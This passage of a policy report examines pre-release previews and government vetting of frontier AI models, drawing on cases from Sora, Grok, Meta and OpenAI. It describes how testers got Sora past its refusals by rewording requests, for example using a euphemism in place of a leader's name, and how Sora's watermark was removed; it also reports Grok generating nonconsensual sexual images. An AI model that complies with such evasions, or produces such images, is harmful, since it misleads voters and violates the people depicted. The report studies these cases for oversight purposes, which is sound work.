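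Just Security argued in June that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without a plausible basis in statute. That may be right, but it did not help much in practice, since Anthropic complied and the models became unavailable within days of their launch. A company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason not to challenge it in court.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore limited access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had relaunched Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, by 8 July. Restoring the less restricted model first makes sense if officials cared more about who was using a model than about what its safeguards would block. That is a reasonable way to limit hacking, because an honest request and a criminal one can look identical.

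It's harder to say what the suspension achieved. Anthropic may have fixed something in the four weeks before Fable 5 returned, or officials may simply have become more comfortable. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration's regulation would work. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and one of the strongest critics of these events, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

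The GPT-5.6 preview began on the day the government allowed Mythos 5 to return, and accounts differ on who chose the partners. O'Brien reports that only customers approved by the administration could use Sol. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration now dictated which organisations got early access, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

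These accounts may all be partly true. A company can submit a list, an official can raise no objection, and afterwards one side can call this sharing information while the other side's critics call it approval. OpenAI behaved as though it needed permission. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement of the limited preview with "Bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as quickly as possible. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and the launch followed the next day.

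Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He said the administration lacked the experts and preparation it needed because it had earlier been dismissive of AI risks. His criticism seems fair for June, when the classified benchmark was not yet due. By August the administration had had time to replace its improvised process with rules.

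### Rules that only participants can read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, White House staff went over it with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that, according to three sources, only participating companies would see the document. Companies that had not been invited did not know what was in it. The order does not require the administration to publish it.

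The administration also hadn't said which models the framework was likely to cover or when testing would begin, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the administration had largely left out developers of open-source models when it showed the framework to companies. The document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Nobody seems to have reported its publication since.

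Would-be partners have had no better luck. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported widespread confusion about it outside the administration. Membership is attractive because a bank with early access can look for holes in its systems before criminals get a similar model, and an ordinary software company can get a head start on its competitors. A head start on competitors has nothing to do with security, but a company that wants one has a strong incentive to describe itself as critical infrastructure.

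This secrecy is easy to justify for the hacking benchmark. If the government published it, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous. But those reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. The government could tell a water company how to apply, or say how long partners will have a model, without revealing any test questions.

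### How Britain lost early access and got it back

The UK AI Security Institute had tested every Anthropic model before release until 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. American bodies did get access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed three weeks later. Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them.

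A senior US official defended the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. The official's account fits those cases only if the Americans finished early enough to leave the British time to test, or if the policy was newer than the official suggested. The order itself allows the government to have a model before "other trusted partners". On one reading, those partners include foreign institutes, which would have to wait.

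The reversal came on 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release without going against the administration (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its access, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping bring ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that anyone who depends on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about whether a deal will hold (*UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, NDTV Profit).

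The dispute lasted only about six weeks, but excluding the British institute removed one of the few official sources of public evidence about new models. The institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests these models, and its results on GPT-5.6 became public when the US Center was no longer publishing such reports. A second team with different methods may also find jailbreaks that the Americans miss, and two governments are less likely than one to keep quiet for political reasons.

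American officials had an argument, since a model that can break into computer networks is a kind of security secret, and each extra organisation that holds it before release could leak it. But the institute already handles such models routinely, and it probably poses less risk than many of the companies that become preview partners.

### What a government's choice does to the evidence

A preview could in theory be more informative if a government picks the partners. Partners chosen by the developer depend on it for their place, and some want to stay on good terms with it. A water company that got its place from the government has less to lose by telling OpenAI that the model is unreliable. Officials can also include organisations that a developer would overlook because they would bring in little revenue. For example, a rural hospital with 20-year-old equipment might find that the model's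 safeguards block the checks its equipment needs, a problem that a large software company would probably never encounter.

But the partner may worry about displeasing the government instead. A hospital that complains that an administration-approved model is dangerous may wonder whether it will get the next one. The order also doesn't specify who receives the partners' reports. If the reports go to security agencies, the developer might see only part of them, and the public even less.

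The sample also becomes less representative of the public, because a government with access to criminal and intelligence records can vet partners more strictly than a company can. A preview limited to approved American infrastructure firms would provide almost no evidence of what anonymous users in 150 countries would do. This hardly matters if the aim is to let defenders fix their software, but it matters a lot if somebody later cites an uneventful preview as evidence that the model is safe to release.

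A government can add knowledge of attackers, which Glasswing's partners lacked and which banks could not get by scanning their own code. The NSA, for example, could tell a developer that a hostile state already has tools as good as the new model, in which case withholding the model protects nobody from that state. It could also tell the developer that one particular skill would give attackers something they have been trying and failing to get.

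Outsiders can't check such advice, and the NSA has its own interests. It breaks into foreign networks, so it may find a strong hacking model useful during the weeks when few others have it. The Congressional Research Service describes the review as a chance to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models but leaves the details to the framework.

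### Time to patch, or power to punish?

Supporters of the government's role also argue that it can save time. The order sets up a clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real and distribute patches. This addresses the bottleneck Glasswing revealed. If ten partners find the same flaw in a widely used program, somebody should make sure its maintainers receive one report with a suggested fix rather than ten in different formats. A developer could organise this for its own partners, as Anthropic did, but only a government is likely to do it across rival companies.

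Some technology executives praised the order as a way to balance safety and innovation, according to Mondaq. OpenAI objected to government-controlled access as a long-term default, but asked policymakers to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money and support. It is consistent to want the government to test models without deciding who can buy them, though that combination also suits a developer best.

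RANE, a company that analyses political risk for businesses, warned in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. Voice Engine's rivals created a similar problem for OpenAI, because a delay gives defenders time only if nobody else releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

Critics from more than one side of politics have complained about unofficial licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary approval system. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, accepted the administration's good intentions but said that secret rules would favour the few large companies allowed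 to read them.

The Center for American Progress is more worried about abuse. With no public criteria, it argues, the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one developer's model while a competitor's went on sale. Both cases are hypothetical, but the administration has been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, a move that a federal judge later called "Orwellian". When the government then restricted Anthropic's models, it may have been acting purely on security grounds, but it had published no criteria that outsiders could use to check.

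The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a calmer version of the same criticism. The NSA's director both oversees the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Adding another assessor would take time and money, but publishing the criteria would take very little of either and would answer most of the complaints about favouritism.

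In Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler want to make government review compulsory. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under their bill, introduced on 10 November, developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

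The bill would improve on the order by covering chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking, but it still leaves out scams, elections and harm to individual users. It would also let a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. That protects companies from the indefinite wait OpenAI feared in June, but an understaffed agency would end up approving models by default.

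## What do journalists, civil-society groups and artists add, and is their advice followed?

The bill before Congress would exclude scams, elections and harm to individual users from the government's review. Journalists, civil-society groups and artists often know more about those harms than a security agency does, and each group knows different things.

Journalists try a product much as the public will. Jess Weatherbed of *The Verge* tested Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, when it came out in August 2025. According to Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), the tool produced topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time Weatherbed used it, although Weatherbed had not specifically asked for nudity. Journalists also investigate harm that a company would rather not discuss, as *Fortune* did with the early complaint about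 Microsoft's Sydney.

Civil-society groups hear from the people harmed, often in languages that a developer's staff don't speak. Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), a study by a non-profit that supports independent media, quotes a group that monitors threats on social media. In that group's country, a post telling people to "go kiss him" can be an instruction to kill the man in the picture. A filter that looks for violent words would miss it.

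Artists and performers can tell a developer how imitation harms them. A voice actor, for example, can say which jobs clients would give to a clone first, and what it is like to hear their own voice in an advertisement they never agreed to. OpenAI tightened its rules for Sora 2 in response to such objections, but only after the fakes had spread.

All three groups see a skewed sample. Satisfied users don't call a victims' helpline, and reporters look for stories. These groups are therefore better at showing that a harm exists and how it feels than at estimating how often it happens.

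### What different kinds of access can reveal

A developer can consult these groups in several ways, and the one it chooses limits what they can tell it. The table's entries are inferences from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | What outsiders do | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press briefing | Watch a demonstration and ask questions | Public worries, and weak points in the company's explanation | Any failure that the demonstration avoids |
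| Advisory meeting | Discuss plans, sometimes repeatedly | Likely effects on people the advisers know well | How the model actually behaves |
| Paid testing | Work through an agreed task | Failures in the areas the developer asked about | Problems the developer didn't think to pay for |
| Hands-on access | Use the model as they like, within the terms | Unexpected uses and failures | Whatever the terms forbid, and whatever testers keep to themselves |

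A reporter at a briefing on a voice cloner can ask what happens if somebody clones a candidate's voice. With hands-on access, the same reporter could clone a consenting colleague's voice and phone the colleague's mother to see whether she is fooled. Some advisers can help without using the model. A domestic-violence charity, for example, can explain how former partners use recordings against people.

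Paying testers allows people who can't afford to work for free to take part, and it gives the developer a right to expect thorough work. It also gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Unpaid testers may feel freer to complain, but many want something else from the developer, such as early access or publicity.

### Twenty false claims and Sora 2

Two weeks after OpenAI released Sora 2, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether the model would make videos of false news. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report in *OpenAI's Sora* that two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora was supposed to refuse to depict public figures. If Sora refused a request, the analysts reworded it up to twice.

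Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots. In another, a supposed Coca-Cola spokesperson announced that the company would not sponsor the Super Bowl because of its halftime performer. The 16 included all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. Sora refused the other four claims, two of which were about medicines, and the analysts couldn't tell why it had refused those and accepted the rest.

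The test needed at most 38 requests. Sora typically generated each video in less than five minutes, so the 16 videos probably took less than an hour and a half to generate. A newsroom with a week's early access could have given OpenAI similar results before the launch.

The 80% success rate is the share of claims for which a determined user got a false video within three tries. It doesn't measure what share of Sora's videos were false. With only 20 claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. NewsGuard didn't compare Sora with rival tools in this test, so the result doesn't show how much Sora added to what propagandists could already do.

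Some other findings are more useful to a developer. A free online tool removed Sora's visible watermark in about four minutes, leaving some blurring. When NewsGuard asked OpenAI about this, a spokesperson listed the company's ways of tracing videos but didn't address how easily the watermark came off. NewsGuard also identified three viral Sora videos, supposedly of police pepper-spraying protesters, that many viewers appeared to believe even though the watermark was still on them. A preview with a few partners could not have shown this reaction, because it depended on an audience of millions.

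On 10 October, Sora refused requests that named Volodymyr Zelensky but made videos resembling him when an analyst asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same wording failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw, or Sora may have responded differently to the same words. If OpenAI did fix it, publishing individual failures helps get those failures fixed but doesn't necessarily improve the filter as a whole.

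NewsGuard later showed Sora videos to three chatbots. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise 92.5% of the videos as AI-made, Grok 95% and Gemini 78%. A worried viewer might well ask ChatGPT whether a video is real, so ChatGPT's weakness made Sora, another OpenAI product, more dangerous. A preview of either product alone would probably have missed this.

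According to RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025), a civil rights group documented how racist, homophobic and misogynistic videos spread because Sora's rules contained no explicit ban on "targeted hate". A red teamer trying to get past a safeguard may not notice that a rule is missing.

### A harm foreseen without any preview

xAI released Grok Imagine on 4 August 2025 and made it free to all users three days later. Users could turn a picture they had generated into a video, and a setting called "Spicy" allowed nudity. On 14 August, 15 organisations led by the Consumer Federation of America asked state and federal law enforcers and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

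The groups had tried the tool on 11 August. It didn't offer the Spicy setting for real photographs that users uploaded, but it would make nude videos from generated images, which could closely resemble real people. The groups warned that xAI could remove the restriction on real photographs at any moment, a small change that "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". They also criticised the age check, which on phones asked for the user's year of birth with 2000 already selected.

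The torrent arrived less than five months later. *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Winters, 2026) describes how xAI let its Grok account on the social network X alter other people's photographs on command, so users could "undress" anyone whose picture appeared there, including children. Gadget Review's *35 State Coalition Demand App & Play Store Delete X* reports a peak of 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour. It also reports that more than half of 20,000 images Grok generated between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children. "Minimal clothing" is a loose category, so that share doesn't show how many of the images were illegal or how many of the people in them had objected.

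The groups had correctly predicted the change and its result. They didn't predict that the bot would post its pictures in a public feed, where the victim's friends could see them and other users could copy the idea. But they had only a public product, a journalist's test and xAI's record of loosening its moderation to work from.

A trusted-partner preview could easily have missed this harm. Partners who tested Grok Imagine in July 2025 with the August safeguards would have found that Spicy didn't work on uploaded photographs, and might have counted that in its favour. The harm came from a decision xAI made later. Predicting that decision required judging the company, and outsiders who have watched xAI for years may do that better than partners who have used the model for a month.

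xAI did what the groups had warned against. The groups had written to law enforcers rather than to xAI, and the response there was slow too. In January, Winters was still urging the American offices to open investigations publicly, and noted that regulators in India, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe had begun to act. He blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company. The coalition's third letter demanded that US federal agencies stop using Grok.

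Advocacy groups issue more warnings than a developer can act on. Judging how much weight these warnings deserve would require also counting those whose predicted harms never occurred. But heeding this one would have required very little of xAI, which only had to leave an existing restriction in place.

### Why artists opened Sora to the public

OpenAI gave about 300 artists free access to the first version of Sora before its release. On 26 November 2024, some of them published a way for anyone to use it, as Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*.

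Elwes, Akten and colleagues explained why in an open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*. They wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but they had come to believe their real job was "art washing", or making Sora look like a useful tool for artists. They said hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company valued at $150 billion, and a competition would reward a few of them with screenings of their films. OpenAI also had to approve every video before an artist could share it, they wrote. The artists said they objected to how OpenAI was running the programme and had nothing against AI as an artistic tool.

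OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists after three hours. By the next day more than 600 people had signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI's Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). That is about twice the number of artists with access, so at least half of the signatories must have been outside supporters. The total doesn't show how many of the testers agreed.

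OpenAI rejected the accusations. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI said hundreds of artists had helped it prioritise new features and safeguards. It also said that taking part was voluntary, and that artists had no obligation to give feedback or even use the tool. They only had to use it responsibly and not share confidential details, the company said.

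That is a fair answer to the charge of exploitation, at least for artists who enjoyed having a free video generator, but it doesn't answer the complaint about approval. If OpenAI approves every clip, the public may see only the flattering ones. An artist who found that Sora could copy a living animator's style could tell OpenAI, but would need its permission to show anyone else. OpenAI had a reason to keep some control, because an unreleased video generator can make convincing fakes. But it could have controlled the videos and still let testers describe the failures in words.

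The programme is also less useful as a test because the artists didn't have to give feedback. If 200 of the 300 artists reported no problems with imitation, OpenAI couldn't tell whether they had looked for any. Paying a smaller group to look for particular problems would have produced better evidence and answered the complaint about unpaid work.

The letter contains little about what Sora might do to artists' livelihoods or styles, the subject on which the artists who wrote it could have taught OpenAI the most. It is mainly evidence about the terms of the preview. It also shows that a partner can be trustworthy in the usual sense, with no wish to defraud anyone, and still deliberately give the public access to the model.

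### Measuring whether a company listens

Developers rarely publish what advisers told them and what happened next. The most detailed evidence comes from social media, in Meta's Trusted Partner programme. The partners are civil-society organisations that report dangerous posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram through a special channel. Meta also consults them on its policies, but they don't preview anything. In February 2023 the programme had 465 partners covering 122 countries, and Meta didn't pay them for their time.

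Internews, itself a partner, gathered the experiences of 24 partners through interviews, surveys and informal discussions. Meta sometimes replied to a report on the same day and sometimes took months. Almost all the partners interviewed had waited more than a month for at least one reply, and more than a third had waited several months. Internews had waited 232 days for an answer to a report about hate speech and incitement to violence against LGBT people, and Meta then decided that the posts didn't break its rules.

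After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partners there typically got an answer from Meta within 72 hours. Partners in Ethiopia, where a war had killed hundreds of thousands of people, regularly waited weeks or months for answers to similar reports. Internews reasonably concluded that Meta could respond quickly when it committed the resources. Elsewhere, the partners with the best experiences tended to be the ones who could message someone they knew at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal.

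Some of the delays and refusals may have led to deaths. One partner reported posts falsely claiming that a man belonged to the Islamic State group. Meta replied that the posts didn't violate its standards, and took them down only after the man was killed and the partner sent a link to the news.

The consultations on policy frustrated partners too. One partner had asked for a safer way to report posts than email and gave Meta a list of requirements. Meta didn't consult the partner until it had a working prototype. Five years later the partner barely used the tool, though Meta cited it to Internews as a success. Internews had also warned Meta that its draft policy on dangerous misinformation was unclear, but saw no sign that the final version reflected the warning.

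Meta objected that a small sample didn't give a full or accurate picture, and blamed earlier delays on the pandemic. It also said that listening to partners didn't mean changing its policies after each piece of feedback. The sample was small, at about 5% of partners, all of them organisations Internews already knew. But Meta had refused to tell its other partners about the study or to share its average response times, which would have settled much of the argument.

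In December 2023 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its content decisions, recommended that Meta assess how well it responded to partners. According to Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025), it resolved 69% of cases within five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81% in the same quarter of 2024. The median time fell from 1.02 days to 0.87.

These figures look much better than the interviews, but the two are compatible. A median of one day means that Meta answered half of the cases within a day, but it doesn't show how long the slowest took. In 2022, 31% of cases took more than five days, and some of those could have taken 232 days. One partner who frequently filed reports told Internews that most replies now came within five days, while about 20% took weeks or never came. Meta's later figures suggest almost the same pattern.

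Meta's figures leave out some of what its partners wanted to know. Meta doesn't explain how it counted reports that never got a final answer. It groups countries by continent, which would hide a gap like the one between Ukraine and Ethiopia. It also doesn't give the share of reports that led it to remove or restore anything.

The number of reported items that Meta's staff passed to the team that writes its rules rose from just over 40 to just over 600 a quarter. This is the closest thing to a measure of influence. Partners were reporting about four times as many items by then, so the share passed on rose from roughly 0.3% to 1.2%. Meta doesn't say how many of the 600 led to a rule change.

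Feedback on an unreleased AI model may be harder to act on than a report about a post, because Meta can read the post and decide, while a warning about a model is often a prediction. But an AI developer could easily keep the same kind of record, listing each concern, when it arrived and what the company did about it. OpenAI has published no such record for the Voice Engine or GPT-5.6 previews.

### How much say participants usually get

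Researchers have long had terms for consultation that changes nothing. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, studied American programmes for poor neighbourhoods and sorted public participation into eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result.

| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's name for the group | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Nonparticipation | Let officials "educate" or "cure" them |
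| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism | Hear, speak and advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | Negotiate, hold most of the votes, or run the programme |

On this ladder, a press briefing is mostly informing, and asking artists for feedback is consultation. An advisory council is close to placation, because its members can advise but the company decides. Arnstein accepted that consultation could be a legitimate step, but argued that by itself it gave people no assurance that anyone would take account of their views. People who were only consulted had merely "participated in participation". She also admitted that the ladder was a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless all want the same thing.

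In one of her examples, which applies well to AI, surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their children. Most of the women didn't know what else they could ask for, and assumed that a modest request was more likely to succeed. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. Similarly, if a developer asks artists which controls a video tool needs, they will probably talk about controls, even if they most want payment for the work used in training.

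*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which a company involves people to make a product look more democratic than it is. The paper distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes the unpaid labour of users whose clicks improve a model, and Sloane and colleagues argue that companies should ask for consent and offer compensation. The Sora artists made much the same demand in 2024. Consultation is short-term and can end up being only for show. Justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, and Sloane and colleagues doubt this is possible for a commercial product.

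They also point out that early consultation becomes less useful as a product spreads beyond the setting in which people gave their advice. For example, OpenAI consulted artists about Sora as a film-making tool and later built a social network around its successor.

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, measured how much influence participants get. They analysed 80 research papers on AI projects that had used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind them. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only 8 involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only 8 let them influence the model itself. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 asked only once.

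None of the 80 let participants conclude that the project shouldn't use AI at all. This is partly because of how Delgado and colleagues chose their sample, since a project that abandoned AI would be unlikely to appear in papers about designing it. But the interviews also suggest that participants often had no say in whether an organisation would deploy AI, even when they could discuss how. These were mostly design projects rather than release decisions, and their leaders wanted people to participate, so a company facing a launch date may well give participants less say.

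*Power to the People?* (2022) describes an older precedent, in which large American companies that made office technology in the 1970s and 1980s adopted participatory design to improve quality and cut costs. Consumers got better products, but participants were very unlikely to gain any power.

If a preview aims only to learn about risks, consulting participants without giving them power might be enough. For example, a red teamer with no vote on the release can still find a jailbreak. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) lists several separate motives for participation, including redistributing power and learning from participants' expertise.

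People stop giving information when nothing comes of it. Two of the partners Internews interviewed had stopped sending reports to Meta because they so often got no reply or waited too long, and others said they were less likely to report. A developer that ignores its advisers may therefore hear fewer complaints each year and wrongly conclude that its products are getting safer.

### When limited advice changed a plan

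Some of the people Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended modest consultation. One admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours of somebody's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. However, one of Meta's partners told Internews that Meta's programme was "worse than nothing", because Meta often did not reply to the partner's reports or took as long as five months to do so. Both views can be right, because the value of consultation depends on whether anybody uses the advice.

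OpenAI's advisers on mental health are a mixed example. In October 2025 the company set up a council of researchers and clinicians, and stated in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it remained responsible for its own decisions. Some of the members had already advised it on parental controls, helping it decide which to build first and making the messages to parents of distressed teenagers sound more caring. The changes were useful, but close to the interface-level influence that Delgado and colleagues found everywhere.

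Sam Altman announced that month that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reported that all the council's members opposed the plan and that one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's age checks were also classifying about 12% of minors as adults, which could have exposed around 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly under-age users to the feature. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that OpenAI continued the work despite the council's opposition.

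In late March 2026, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. It said it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, which were close to its advisers' worries. But The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the decisive objections may have come from investors, who saw little profit in the feature and a large risk to the company's reputation. Some employees objected too, and engineers had trouble stopping the model from describing illegal acts. The council's advice wasn't enough by itself, but it may have strengthened the case of the people who could stop the launch.

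Even an adviser with formal standing can lose influence quickly. Meta refused to give Internews figures on how fast it responded to reports, but later published similar figures because the Oversight Board had asked for an assessment. Yet in January 2025 Meta made a far larger change, ending its fact-checking programme and loosening its content rules, without consulting the board, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

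Voice Engine is the clearer case of consultation working. The Japan Times reported that feedback led OpenAI to scale back that release, though the people who gave it had no formal power over the decision. OpenAI had not yet launched Voice Engine's cloning or ChatGPT's erotic mode when it changed its plans, so it could follow the advice without taking anything away from paying customers.

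## How is a preview turned into a release decision?

OpenAI scaled back Voice Engine after hearing from outsiders, but it hasn't published who weighed their warnings or what evidence would have led it to ignore them. A developer has to take several steps between a partner's complaint and a launch, and outsiders see only parts of them. The table generalises from the previews described so far.

| Step | What developers usually publish | What they usually leave out |
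|---|---|---|
| Choosing partners | A few names and a rough total | Who applied, and why the company turned some away |
| Setting questions | A broad aim, such as learning about safeguards | Any result that would count as a failure |
| Recording use | That they monitor partners | How much partners used the model, and how often monitoring caught something |
| Collecting feedback | Success stories | Complaints, and how many partners gave no feedback |
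| Deciding | Which committee or executives decide | The arguments against release |
| Giving reasons | A report on the model's risks, often on launch day | Which findings changed the plan |
| Watching after release | Selected cases of misuse | Whether the preview had predicted them |

There are exceptions. OpenAI published how many images DALL-E 2's early users made and what share of them it flagged. It later compared its forecasts of ChatGPT's misbehaviour with what happened after release.

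The most serious omission is probably a definition of failure. OpenAI came closest to one with GPT-2, but it didn't say which findings would change its plan. Without a limit set in advance, almost any result can look acceptable once a launch date is near. If 3 of 200 test calls with a cloned voice fool a bank clerk, one manager can call that a 98.5% success rate and another can call it three successful frauds. The company should decide how many such calls it would accept before testing starts.

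### What companies promise in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to meet these. Its chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to releasing a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

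Bad preview results could therefore stop a release under the Code. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable and judges its own results. It must justify the criteria and include a safety margin, for example to allow for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do. The company must give the EU's AI Office a full report by the time it releases the model, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. The Code doesn't require the company to wait for the office's approval before release.

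The drafters mention limiting access to vetted users, and widening it gradually, as an example of a safeguard, but don't list it among the ways of evaluating a model. Evaluation is mainly the job of the company's own testers and independent outside evaluators. A company must use outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Evaluators should have enough time, which the drafters consider to be at least 20 working days for most risks and methods.

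GPT-5.6's partners had the model for about half that long, although the private firms attacking its safeguards had longer. Evaluators have also run short of time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes Anthropic as saying that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

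Some of the Code's reporting duties would fill gaps in the table. A company must tell the AI Office how it decided to go ahead, whether input from outsiders informed the decision, and how independent evaluators' findings informed it. But companies publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

After release, companies must keep looking for new evidence. The drafters suggest gathering it through user feedback, bug bounties, anonymous reporting and regular conversations with the people affected. Companies must also give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 working days. None of OpenAI's Voice Engine partners is known to have had such protection.

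A voice cloner sold on its own would probably fall outside the chapter, which covers only the most capable general-purpose models. Its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be affected. If a company built voice cloning into such a model, it would have to consider "harmful manipulation", which the drafters define as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. That definition fits imitating a candidate to mislead voters much better than imitating a grandson to defraud his grandparents.

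### OpenAI's framework, and a release it cancelled

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its main policy on severe risks. It focuses on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that can improve itself. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. An internal safety group reviews both, judges the remaining risk, and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

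A partner who found a way to get help with a cyberattack could therefore produce evidence that bears directly on a release. Evidence that the model was excellent at defrauding pensioners would be harder to use. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as one of the framework's critical risks. The company has since written a separate document for its legal duties, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does include risk levels for harmful manipulation. A warning about fake election speeches might have more influence on a release under that document.

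*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't set the level of assurance OpenAI needs, so the company isn't committing to much. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which makes the argument about rivals from Voice Engine part of its policy.

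Still, a threshold set in advance can change what a company does. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level meant stronger safeguards, including during development.

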